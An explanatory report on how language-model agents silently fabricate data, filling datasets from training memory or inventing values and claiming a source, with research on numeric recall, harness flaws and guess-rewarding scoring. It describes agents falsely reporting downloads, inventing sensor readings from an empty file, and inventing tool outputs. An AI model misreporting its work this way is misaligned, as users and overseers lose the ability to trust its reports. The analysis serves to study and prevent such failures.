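# Silent data fabrication by language-model agents: when datasets are filled from training memory instead of the source

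## What it means for an agent to fill a dataset from memory

Language models now do a good deal of routine data work, such as fetching figures from a source the user names, cleaning them and charting them. In silent data fabrication, the model supplies some or all of the figures itself, either from what it learned in training or by inventing them, and presents them as the source's. The fabrication is *silent* when the output includes no error message, warning or admission.

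In a constructed example, an economist asks a model to download ten years of annual unemployment rates for five countries from an international statistics office, save them to a file and plot them. The model can run Python code with internet access. It writes in its working notes that it knows these figures, then types all fifty into a script as a table. The script saves the table and draws a line chart that names the office as the source. It runs without an error, and the model reports that it has downloaded and plotted the data, although it downloaded nothing.

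An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their results and acting again. A *tool call* is the model's request to run code, query a database or fetch a page. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the *harness*, the software around the model, passes it on, returns the result and determines when the run ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness also keeps the *trace*, a step-by-step record of the run, including every tool call and its output. In the unemployment case, the trace holds one tool call, which ran the script, and no request to the statistics office. The economist gets only the file, the chart and the closing message, and would have to open the trace to find this out.

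*Training memory* is the information stored in the model's weights after training, as opposed to text or data that it receives during the run. *Retrieval* means obtaining values from the named source during the run, through a tool call that the harness executed. The fifty numbers came from training memory without retrieval, so each is a *fabricated value*, meaning a value that the agent presents as coming from a source although it did not obtain it there. The economist understandably trusted the numbers, assuming that an agent with internet access had used it. *The Agent That Narrated a Number It Should Have Computed*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, points out that an agent can be "connected to" a database without having "consulted" it, and that the output looks the same either way.

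### Five ways to misrepresent a source

The unemployment file could have gone wrong in other ways, and some of them have little to do with memory.

| What went wrong | In the unemployment file | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled value | The agent types in a rate that it absorbed in training | A script with the numbers typed in, no request to the office |
| Invented value | The agent has absorbed nothing about a country's rate and makes one up | The same, or a failed request and then made-up numbers |
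| Tool result reported although no tool ran | The agent writes that it queried the office's database, and lists the rates | No executed tool call |
| Partial result treated as complete | The office's server returns six of the ten years, and the agent reports their mean as the ten-year average | A real request and a short reply |
| Real value attached to the wrong item | The agent downloads youth unemployment and labels it total unemployment | A real request, with the value under another name |

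Researchers have logged real cases of all five. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for the Earth sciences between 2023 and 2026. They warn against inferring rates from the collection, so it is useful as a set of examples. In one case that looks like plain recall, an answer placed an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although the data that the system had supplied to the model contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, and nothing in the output distinguished it from the numbers that were based on data.

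Agents often remember relevant information even when a task is designed to require search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took away agents' search tools and tested them on questions from existing search benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions about obscure facts on the open web, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still scored 20.4, and MiniMax M2.5 scored a good deal higher. Without search tools, the agents could not have retrieved the correct answers. Annual unemployment rates are far less obscure than the facts BrowseComp asks for, so an agent that says it knows them may well be right, at least approximately.

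Invention is easiest to recognise when the agent had nothing to remember. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in research agents, a Claude model received a machine-sensor data file with a nine-column header and no rows. The agent reported "Data loaded, shape: (2400, 9)" and gave a vibration level of 3.50 mm/s, a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a speed of 1,487 revolutions per minute. It did not disclose that it had made up the readings. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents using a cruder method after a download failed. The agents used a random-number generator to fill variables with names like those of climate-model output.

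The line between recall and invention is blurred, though. The Claude model cannot have remembered readings that never existed, but it presumably drew on a general impression of how warm a bearing runs. A model with a vague impression of one country's labour market could likewise produce a rate that is two points off, which could be called either poor recall or educated invention. The difference would not be visible in the finished file. *PRBench* (2026), which has agents reproduce physics papers end to end, groups all such cases as output files that meet the format requirements but contain fabricated data instead of computed data, including values hardcoded into the script. The economist's table of fifty typed-in numbers would fit that description.

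A result reported without a tool run differs from the other categories because it is defined by a false account of an action. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, classifies it as an "execution hallucination", in which an agent claims to have completed a step that it never performed. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for training and testing detectors, uses the label "Missing Tool" for a response that claims, for example, to have retrieved a live price when no such tool exists or the model never called it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that the share of traces with such reports ranged from 0 to 42.5% across 13 mostly older or smaller models, all tested in one harness. The category overlaps with recall and invention, since an agent that reports unemployment rates from a database query it never ran must still recall or invent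 those rates. It deserves a separate name because an auditor can prove it by showing that the trace contains no executed call, without checking any of the numbers.

### Why real numbers in the wrong place are a separate problem

Silent data fabrication, in the strict sense, covers recalled values, invented values and results reported without running a tool, because none of these come from the source. When an agent returns a partial result or misattributes a value, it did reach the source and the numbers are genuine. The dataset is still wrong, often with no visible sign of the error, but these errors have a different cause and need a different fix.

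Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750, because a truncated read had returned half the rows. They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts incomplete or corrupted tool output as valid and builds an answer on it. They also count the $32,000 as a fabrication. This report uses the word more narrowly, which matters when reading their error rates. The $32,000 is wrong, but it is a *grounded value*, meaning one that appears in a logged tool output or that an auditor can recompute from one. Sometimes the agent is barely at fault. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a request for a time series whose end date lay in the future. The tool returned the part that existed, reported success for the full period, and stored the short file under the full date range,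 so every later request had the same gap.

Misattribution can be even harder to notice. In the same catalogue, a request for 2019 profiles from Argo, the global fleet of ocean floats, returned good records from 2006, and a request for an Antarctic ice core returned a Greenland core as the top result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, and the rest were absent from the files. This shows that an unsupported number is weak evidence that the agent invented it, though the proportion may not hold for agents that download statistics, because the sample comes from a single benchmark in which agents ran their own experiments.

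Suppose the economist notices that Spain's rate for 2019 differs from the one on the office's website. If the agent typed the table from memory, the other 49 numbers are equally suspect and the only repair is to fetch the data. If the agent downloaded the youth rate by mistake, one corrected query fixes the file. If the server sent only six of the ten years, those six may be correct. A diagnosis of "hallucination" could refer to any of these causes, so the economist couldn't use it to choose a repair.

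Automatically checking whether each reported value appears anywhere in the agent's output files does not separate them either. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, the check accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. It can also accept recalled numbers. If the economist's script prints its typed-in table to the screen, the harness logs the printout as tool output, and all fifty values pass even though the agent typed them in itself. An auditor needs a *provenance log*, in which the harness, not the model, records where and when the agent obtained each piece of data.

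Real runs also mix the categories. In one incident described by Kuznetsov and colleagues, an agent tried every route to a cloud archive of climate-model output, reached a payment page that only a human could get past, and then made up the fields it could not download. An agent that receives six years of unemployment data and fills in the other four from memory would produce a file of retrieved and fabricated values, with nothing to show which are which. It is therefore safer to apply the categories to single values than to whole datasets.

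### What the word "fabrication" leaves out

Here "fabrication" describes where a value came from and implies nothing about intent, though in ordinary speech the word suggests lying. Research-misconduct rules already separate the two to some extent. Under *Title 42* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a finding of misconduct in research with Public Health Service support requires separate proof that the person acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". Gurram's automatic validator ignores intent altogether. It marks a trace as fabricated if the answer asserts values although the harness executed no call, or claims a change to the database that never succeeded. This is the practical choice for datasets. The economist's agent wrote in its notes that it knew the figures, which may reflect misplaced confidence, a habit from training or something worse, but the file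 needs the same correction in every case.

The definition also depends on how the agent presents a value, so it excludes legitimate practices such as the use of synthetic data, meaning artificial records built to resemble real ones. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) mentions several good uses, including rebalancing a medical dataset in which some groups are scarce and protecting privacy in face recognition. Such data becomes objectionable when someone describes it as the results of actual experiments. Kuznetsov and colleagues saw a similar misrepresentation early in the development of one of their systems, which published made-up lookup tables and stand-in climate averages at high confidence, citing real datasets that had not been used to make them.

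The other is an answer that the model openly gives from memory. If the agent had labelled its chart "approximate figures from memory, not downloaded", the economist would have had the same fifty numbers, but none would have been fabricated. She might reasonably have been annoyed, since she had asked for a download, but she would have known where the numbers came from. ToolHACE makes this distinction in its labels by giving background knowledge that a model adds without claiming to have used a tool its own category, separate from "Missing Tool".

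### When the remembered number is right

Even if all fifty numbers matched the office's website, they would still be fabricated in the sense defined above. People are most likely to resist this part of the definition, because citing a source seems harmless when it happens to contain the same figures.

Research on citations has found the same problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the model's statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on that document. A model that already has the answer can write it first and then attach whatever passage seems to fit, which they call post-rationalization. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

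Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven changed in this way. The model is small and old, so this rate should not be generalized to other models, but the case shows that a correct answer is not evidence that its citation identifies where the answer came from.

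Statistics offices revise their figures, and the version of a statistic published on a given date is called a *vintage*. A file that the agent claims to have downloaded today should contain today's vintage. A recalled number comes from whichever vintage the training text quoted, which may differ between countries. Even if the number exactly matches the published figure this month, it may no longer match after the next revision. The economist can only confirm the match by downloading the data, which is what the agent was originally asked to do.

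Values filled from memory are least reliable for the most recent years. Every model has a *training cutoff*, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the last of the ten years falls after the cutoff, the model has no published rate to recall for that year, but it can still enter a plausible figure beside nine exact ones.

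## How accurately models recall published numbers

A dataset filled from a model's memory could be entirely correct. How close each recalled number comes to the published one depends mainly on how often people have repeated it in writing. In tests published in 2026, two Claude models gave the US unemployment rate to within a quarter of a percentage point for every month the tester asked about. A newer Claude model correctly answered only about a quarter of statistical questions on African countries.

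### How training leaves numbers in the weights

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. The procedure repeats this across an enormous amount of text without storing a table. If thousands of articles give Spain's unemployment rate for 2019 as 14.1%, the model comes to assign a high probability to "14.1" where that rate would come next. An agent that says it knows the figure is producing this probable continuation.

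Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, tested how often a model must see a number to recall it. Kotawala invented a monthly series of 480 values, which no model could have seen, and trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on text that mentioned each value once, five times or twenty times. The test ranked each month's true value against wrong candidates by the probability the model gave them. After one mention, the true value ranked first in 13% of cases, which is no better than guessing. After five mentions, it ranked first in 67%. After twenty, it ranked first in 93%, and the model could also write out all 30 values tested, to the last decimal.

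The counts do not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and do most of their learning in a different kind of training. The errors are more informative, because they show that the model had tied real numbers to roughly the right date. When the true value did not rank first in the five-mention models, the top-ranked value was usually the one for the month before or after. This happened in 11 of 15 cases in one run and in all six in another.

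Web sources also give conflicting figures. A news story from the day of release gives one growth rate for a quarter, and a table from three years later gives another, often with no date beside either. Training raises the probability of both figures, so the model may recall either one or produce a number in between.

Other numbers appear in the training text only once, perhaps in a table cell far from the headings that explain it. The model retains little or nothing of that cell, but it has learned the usual level and trend, so it will most likely produce a number that fits them. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) describe a similar error with a date. The US employment report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, but the report for December 2014 came out a week late, on 9 January. When they asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 to imagine that it was early January 2015 and name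 the latest report, it confidently named the December report, which had not yet been released, apparently because it followed the usual schedule.

### The Federal Reserve staff study

That example comes from a wider test of how well a model remembers US economic statistics. Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board and Karra of Carnegie Mellon University asked the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, with no internet access or tools, for quarterly values of four series from the 1940s onward. They told it to give the fully revised value as one number, not a range, and to estimate if it was unsure. The model reasoned step by step before answering. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

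The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for four of the decades. This measure of typical error gives large misses extra weight.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Consumer price inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

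The model recalled monthly US unemployment rates with an error of 0.07 percentage points, which is smaller than the last digit of the official figures, published to one decimal place. Its GDP growth estimates followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarterly swings, and for the period since the 1980s they averaged about 0.3 points too high. For industrial production, it reproduced almost none of the quarterly movement.

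Part of this gap comes from the units. The growth figures show how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, and annualising them this way multiplies any error in the quarterly change by about four. Volatility probably matters too. Unemployment moves slowly, so a model that mistakenly recalls the neighbouring quarter's rate is off by a tenth or two of a percentage point. The same mistake with GDP growth can produce an error of several points.

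Volatility also complicates the comparison between decades. Crane and colleagues point out that the economy was more volatile in the 1950s, so a model with an equally imprecise memory of every period would still make larger errors in the early ones. Larger errors for the 1950s are therefore not enough to show that the model remembers that decade worse because people wrote less about it online.

The table reports errors for the average of ten answers, and averaging removes some of the noise. An agent that types a table into a script answers only once for each cell, so its errors would probably be larger. Repeated estimates of GDP growth for the same quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. This barely fell when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, was set to zero. However, Crane and colleagues mention that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found more accurate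 recall in a similar study, and suspect that the model or the prompt explains the difference.

They also tested whether the model knew when statistics had come out. For each day in the 60 weeks from January 2014, they asked it for the latest release of 13 monthly indicators as of that day. The model did not do badly on any single indicator, but on 20.2% of days it wrongly treated at least one unpublished figure as available in more than half of its answers. If a model filled in a dataset's release dates from memory, some would therefore be wrong even where the values were right.

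### How recalled figures blend vintages

The trouble with GDP is partly that it has several correct answers, one for each vintage. Crane and colleagues asked whether the model's memory kept them apart. They took the recalled growth rates for 1980 to 2019 and fitted them as a weighted average of the first release and the fully revised figure:

recalled value = *w* × first release + (1 − *w*) × revised value + error

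Here *w* is the weight on the first release. If the model had recalled only revised figures, as instructed, *w* would have been zero. The estimate was 0.41. When the model was told to recall first releases instead, *w* should have been one, but it rose only to 0.66.

Suppose a statistics office first reported growth of 2.0% for some quarter and later revised it to 3.0%. On average, the model would recall 2.59% (0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0) when asked for the revised figure and 2.34% (0.66 × 2.0 + 0.34 × 3.0) when asked for the first release, although the office published neither number.

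The error term in the first of these fits was typically about 1.4 points, larger than the revision in the example, so the recalled figure could easily be 1.2% or 4.0%. The blend is detectable only across many quarters, where the model's errors tend to lean towards the version that the prompt did not ask for.

The fit also does not show how the model blends first releases with revised figures. The model could average two partly remembered figures for the same quarter, or recall the first release for some quarters and the revised figure for others. Either would produce an intermediate weight. The second would be just as bad for someone using the data, because a column that switches between vintages from row to row does not match any file the office published.

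Models may also mix values from different quarters within one vintage. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to how far the next quarter's growth surprised professional forecasters. A simple comparison showed no relationship. In data since 1990, excluding 2020, a one-point surprise was associated with a recalled figure about 0.16 points higher once they controlled for recent growth and the forecast itself. They reasonably treat this as preliminary evidence, since the result depends on the controls.

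Users rarely specify which vintage of the data they want, and models do not reliably mention it. *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*, an America's DataHub project that tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, reports that AI systems often miss footnotes, release notes and revision documents unless the prompt explicitly asks about them.

### Recall from a date alone in 2026 models

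Kotawala tested newer models than Claude Sonnet 3.5, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were current in the spring of 2026. The models had to give the value of a named public series for a given month, without tools or documents. The main series, from the economist Kenneth French's free online library, was the monthly return on the US stock market minus the return on Treasury bills. The library also holds five related series that journalists rarely quote, such as the difference in return between small and large companies. A model that only invented plausible returns should do about equally well on all six.

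The table shows how often the answers came within 0.25 percentage points of the published value. Each S&P 500 and Nasdaq figure is based on about 40 months, and each market-return figure is based on about 120 answers.

| Monthly series | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 return | 100% | 85% | 63% | 38% |
| Nasdaq Composite return | 88% | 63% | 23% | 8% |
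| Market return above Treasury bills | 60% | 35% | 48% | 12% |
| Each of the five related series | 12% or less | 9% or less | 15% or less | 11% or less |

Opus 4.7 had in effect memorised the monthly history of the S&P 500, at least for the months in the sample. It was less accurate on less familiar series, although they all describe American shares and are free to download. General skill with numbers can't easily explain that pattern. Recall was also worse for older data. The correlation between Opus's recalled market returns and the true ones was 0.99 for 1965 to 2020 but 0.50 for a sample of months between 1926 and 1965. For Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.98 to 0.31.

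Correlation can make recall look better than it is. Sonnet 4.6's answers for the market return had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, but only about a third were within a quarter of a point. A chart of these answers would still rise and fall in the right places. The samples are also small, and GPT-5.4's correlation varied from 0.70 in one set of 40 months to 0.94 across three other sets.

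Outside finance, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the US unemployment rate to within 0.25 percentage points in all 60 of their answers. Kotawala notes that this is an easy test, because the rate usually moves by only about 0.1 points a month. Consumer price inflation moves more, but Opus was still within 0.25 points in all 30 months, and Sonnet was within that range in 93% of its answers.

Kotawala also counts average monthly temperatures in the United States as well recalled, with correlations of about 0.99 for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This is less convincing, because a model could get a high correlation just by giving low figures for winter and high ones for summer. Only 36% of Sonnet's answers and 20% of GPT-5.4's were within half a degree Fahrenheit. For 4 of 30 months, Opus recalled a real number for the wrong measure. Its answers, such as −1.8 for an August, matched the official record of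 departures from the long-run average.

A model that can recall two values cannot necessarily compare them. Kotawala gave Sonnet 4.6 pairs of months and asked it to rank their market returns. It was right 52.5% of the time, or 55% when the prompt forced it to choose, and with 60 pairs neither result is distinguishable from chance. Kotawala's explanation is that a date and a series name trigger one very probable number, and that the model has no table in which to look up two entries and compare them. The test covered only one model and one series, which is too little to generalise from. Still, someone who tests an agent's memory with questions like "which year was higher?" could wrongly conclude that it has not memorised the data.

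Asking Sonnet to think step by step made its recall worse, cutting the share of answers within 0.25 points from 34% to 15%. Crane and colleagues had told their model to reason step by step to improve its answers, so their error sizes may partly reflect the prompt. However, the two papers used different models and series, and neither reports rerunning Crane and colleagues' questions without that instruction.

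Models' memory of published numbers can also affect columns meant to hold something else. Kotawala asked models to score the mood of the US stock market in a given month, giving them only the date. Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with actual returns. After Kotawala removed the part of the scores that tracked Sonnet's own recalled returns, the correlation dropped to 0.02. If an agent filled in a "market sentiment" column this way, the scores would seem to explain returns remarkably well because they would already contain information about those returns. Researchers who replicate such work have to control for the model's recall of returns.

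Kotawala tried to stop the recall with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One version mildly discouraged the model from giving historical values, a stricter one told it to refuse and explain why, and another told it to send the user to French's data library. Kotawala then tried to get around the instructions by adding phrases to the questions, such as an insistence that the information was public. The mild version blocked 479 of 480 attempts on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the other two blocked all of them.

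The mild instruction barely reduced usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score for 18 ordinary finance questions fell from 4.00 to 3.97. Telling the models to send users to the library lowered it to 3.50, because they then also refused to give rough estimates, such as the approximate size of the 2008 market fall. These results are encouraging for chatbots, but the models had no way to fetch data, so the results do not show that an agent with the same instruction would download the data or keep recalled numbers out of a script.

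### What happens near the training cutoff

Recall starts to get worse before the training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 3.5's training data ended in April 2024, and Crane and colleagues found that for most of their series the errors roughly doubled over the preceding year. They suggest that the training data contained little text about those months. News stories mention a new figure at once, but the books and academic papers that discuss it come out months or years later.

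When Crane and colleagues asked for values up to 2027, the model supplied numbers even for dates after the cutoff, continuing each series along a smooth path. Its written reasoning showed that it was forecasting, but a file containing only the numbers would not show this.

Newer models behaved differently in Kotawala's test. When asked for market returns for the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, Opus 4.7 answered for eight months and Sonnet 4.6 for three. For the rest, they mostly declined and said the month was beyond their knowledge. Sonnet stopped answering from April 2025, even though it gave its own cutoff as July 2025. Kotawala reports that the answers the models did give were still highly accurate, with correlations close to 0.99, but Sonnet's correlation is based on only three months.

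Some of this may be progress, but Crane and colleagues had told their model to make an estimate if unsure, which almost ruled out a refusal. Companies' training choices also matter. Kotawala asked eight models for monthly returns on five financial series that do not exist. The three Claude models declined all 180 questions, while the five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number in 295 of 300 cases. Those five included GPT-5.4, which recalled real market returns well, so a model's accuracy on famous data is a poor guide to what it will do when it has nothing to recall.

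### Small places and rarely quoted tables

Most of the encouraging results concern American headline statistics, which may be the most quoted economic numbers in the world. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark published in November, covers much less familiar material. It tested Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model Kotawala tested, on questions about all 54 African countries. Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of the questions on politics and 95.8% of those on culture, but only 26.0% of more than 5,000 questions on statistics such as fertility, mortality and economic indicators.

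Population size and the age of a figure do not seem to be the main causes of poor recall. Nigeria has the largest population in Africa, yet Opus 5's overall score for it was 36.0%, below the average for the continent. Accuracy on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census was 9.2%, no better than on figures from 2024, so eighteen extra years online had apparently not helped. *NaijaFacts* attributes this to the form the statistics take, not to their absence. That fits the idea that a model learns a number well only when it appears in sentences with its name and date, so an old figure in a survey table would benefit little from its age.

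In May 2026 the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published an evaluation of how language models answer questions about US public education and workforce data. In their October follow-up, *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data*, Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez (2026) write that the answers were often of low quality. According to Giving Compass's summary, the models could define terms and describe in general where to find data, but their answers were much worse when a question called for a specific figure, such as enrolment at one school or the earnings of graduates from one programme. They were worse still when the task required code or a finished product such as a file.

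The Urban Institute's result reflects finding and using data as well as recalling it, so it does not give an error rate for recall alone. But it covers the kind of request people are likely to give an agent. Few people have written about enrolment at a particular primary school in a particular year, so a model that cannot reach the source would have to base any figure on the typical size of such a school. A made-up figure of 412 pupils would look normal.

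Models are more accurate when they can access the data. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, the U.S. Digital Corps (2026) connected models to US government datasets through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to outside tools and data. Accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* (2026) compared models that could open the data and run code with models that could do neither. Without this access, the models' errors were often large enough to change the conclusions a decision maker might draw. These results are a good reason to have models retrieve most data from the source, even if they can recall the S&P 500 almost perfectly.

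### What to expect in a file filled from memory

The economist's file probably falls somewhere in the middle. National unemployment rates change slowly, are revised only lightly, and are quoted constantly in newspapers. For a large economy in the middle years of her ten-year period, a strong 2026 model may well recall the published rate to the decimal. That guess is based on tests with American data, and recall is likely to be worse for a smaller country whose figures appear mostly in official tables. For any country, the figures for the last year or two are the most suspect.

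Almost any other request would give her less accurate data. District unemployment figures would be mostly plausible guesses. Quarterly GDP growth for the same five countries would probably show recessions at the right times, but many cells could be off by a percentage point or more, and some would match neither the first release nor any later revision. Someone who suspects the file could at least find those mismatches by checking it against the published vintages.

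## Why an agent reports data without having fetched it

The economist's agent had internet access and could run code, so it could have downloaded the unemployment rates, but nothing in the setup prevented it from typing them from memory instead. Tests on older models show that a badly designed harness makes such shortcuts much more common. Training probably contributes too, because many scoring schemes give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting a gap.

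### The choice between a tool call and an answer

The harness combines a request with the standing instructions and a description of each tool, and passes them to the model as one text. The model continues this text piece by piece. It may write a tool call, which is a short passage in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. When the harness finds a tool call in the output, it runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and has the model continue.

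The model can also continue with the answer itself, such as a remembered "14.1" for Spain in 2019, even when no tool output precedes it. A harness that only checks for tool calls cannot determine whether the number came from a tool result or from training memory.

In the economist's run, the agent began the script with a table instead of a request for a file from the statistics office. A request would have led to real data, but once the agent had started a table, the natural way to continue was to fill in the cells. The false closing message was also a natural continuation, because the economist had asked for a download and the last message of a task like this usually reports that the agent has done what the user asked.

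Ordinary training text may encourage agents to report data without fetching it. A newspaper article gives an unemployment rate and names the office that published it, but doesn't show the reporter looking it up. Such articles give a model many examples of figures with a source attached, but very few of people fetching them. Developers later train models to use tools, which should counteract this, but models can still follow the earlier pattern.

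### Gurram's experiment with 13 models

Gurram measured how often agents report a result without running a tool. The tasks included looking up the weather, booking calendar events, checking patients' records and finding products, all with simulated tools. The weather tool, for example, generated its values at random from the city and date it received, so no model could have learned them in training. An agent that gave a temperature without calling the tool must have made it up.

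All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Most did 200 tasks each, and three did 50. Gurram also used these runs to study what happens when the first tool call contains a wrong input. This does not distort the count below, because an agent that made no call had no input to corrupt.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 42.5% |
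| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 12% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 0% |

The last column comes from an automatic rule that flagged a run if the agent had received no tool output but still asserted a result. When Gurram had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same runs, the rule was right nearly every time it flagged one, but it missed about a third of the cases the judge found. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge's rate was 65.5%. Gurram treats the judge's figures as provisional until people have labelled the runs.

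Models that skip tools more often generally fabricate more, but skipping a tool does not always lead to fabrication. The judge found a fabricated result in 28 of the 30 runs where GPT-4.1-mini made no tool call, but in only 29 of the 120 where GPT-4o-mini made none. Refusals, placeholders and statements of intent don't count as fabrication. Larger models don't necessarily fabricate less, since Qwen2.5-14B fabricated in at least 17% of runs and the 7B version in none.

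### How the harness turned requests into inventions

Gurram's prompt told each model to work in a loop, writing an action, reading the tool's output and eventually writing a final answer. But the harness did not make the model wait for the output, because it set no *stop sequence*, a string that halts the model's writing as soon as it appears. A model could request the weather in Mumbai and, on the next line, give a final answer of 31°C. The harness gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run without executing the request.

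Gurram found that in 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written an action and a final answer together. It wrote the request but kept going as though the output had arrived. The harness then discarded the request, so the model never received the output that might have corrected it. By the judge's count, 272 of the 469 runs contained a fabricated result.

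The interface strongly affects how often at least one model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with *native function calling*, where the model issues calls through a dedicated format and waits for the result. The comparison counts only tool calls, so it does not show how far fabrication fell. Since the weights were the same in both cases, Gurram reasonably concludes that the rates in the table describe models in this harness, not models in general.

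In a pilot to check whether simulated tools had affected behaviour, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They answered confidently without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference within the ten-point margin Gurram had set in advance. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a rate 8.8 points lower when the tools were real. These percentages can't be compared with those in the table because the pilot used different tasks, including general questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without tools.

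In 33 cases, a model gave an unsupported answer in one condition but not in the other. In 23 of these, the model's choice about whether to call a tool differed between the conditions before any tool had run, so the tools could not have caused the difference. The same agent can evidently fetch data on one attempt and skip it on the next. If the economist had tested her agent once and seen it download a file, that would have been weak evidence about its next run.

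### Fixing the harness

Gurram suggests three remedies. A stop sequence after the action would cut the model off before it could write the tool's output itself. Native function calling has much the same effect. The harness could also reject a final answer that follows an action it has not executed. Since nearly all the runs without a call had the same fault, these changes would probably prevent much of the fabrication in this experiment. This prediction is based on the mechanism, and the reduction has not been measured.

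The economist's agent would have passed all three checks because the harness executed its only call, the script containing the typed-in table, before the closing message. The file would have passed even under a rule that rejected every answer without an executed call.

A narrower rule could require a successful request to the statistics office before the agent names the office as its source. This rule would have caught this file, but someone would have to define in the harness which requests count, and it would still miss an agent that downloaded one country's rates and typed in the other four from memory.

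Users report the same problem in newer agents. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent web page, collects complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. Users say it reports that a command succeeded when the command never ran. In one complaint, the model invented both a tool's output and an instruction from the user after some calls in a batch were cancelled. The complaints don't include a failure rate, but they suggest that fabrication can also happen outside experimental harnesses like Gurram's.

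### Why training can reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students facing hard exam questions. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that a guess is correct, the expected scores are:

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

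"I don't know": 0

When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, however unsure the model is. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 20 questions would average six points by guessing and get none by admitting ignorance. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

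Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers, for example by subtracting *c* points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

An agent that can download data may still score higher by filling in values from memory. Suppose a grader only compares the agent's table with the published figures and gives one point for each correct value. If downloads succeed 90% of the time and the agent recalls a famous series correctly 95% of the time, it averages 0.95 points per value from memory and 0.90 from downloading. For an obscure series that the agent recalls correctly only 20% of the time, downloading is the better strategy. But if the download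 fails, guessing still averages 0.20 points per value, while admitting the failure earns none. A grader that also checked the agent's trace could remove both incentives.

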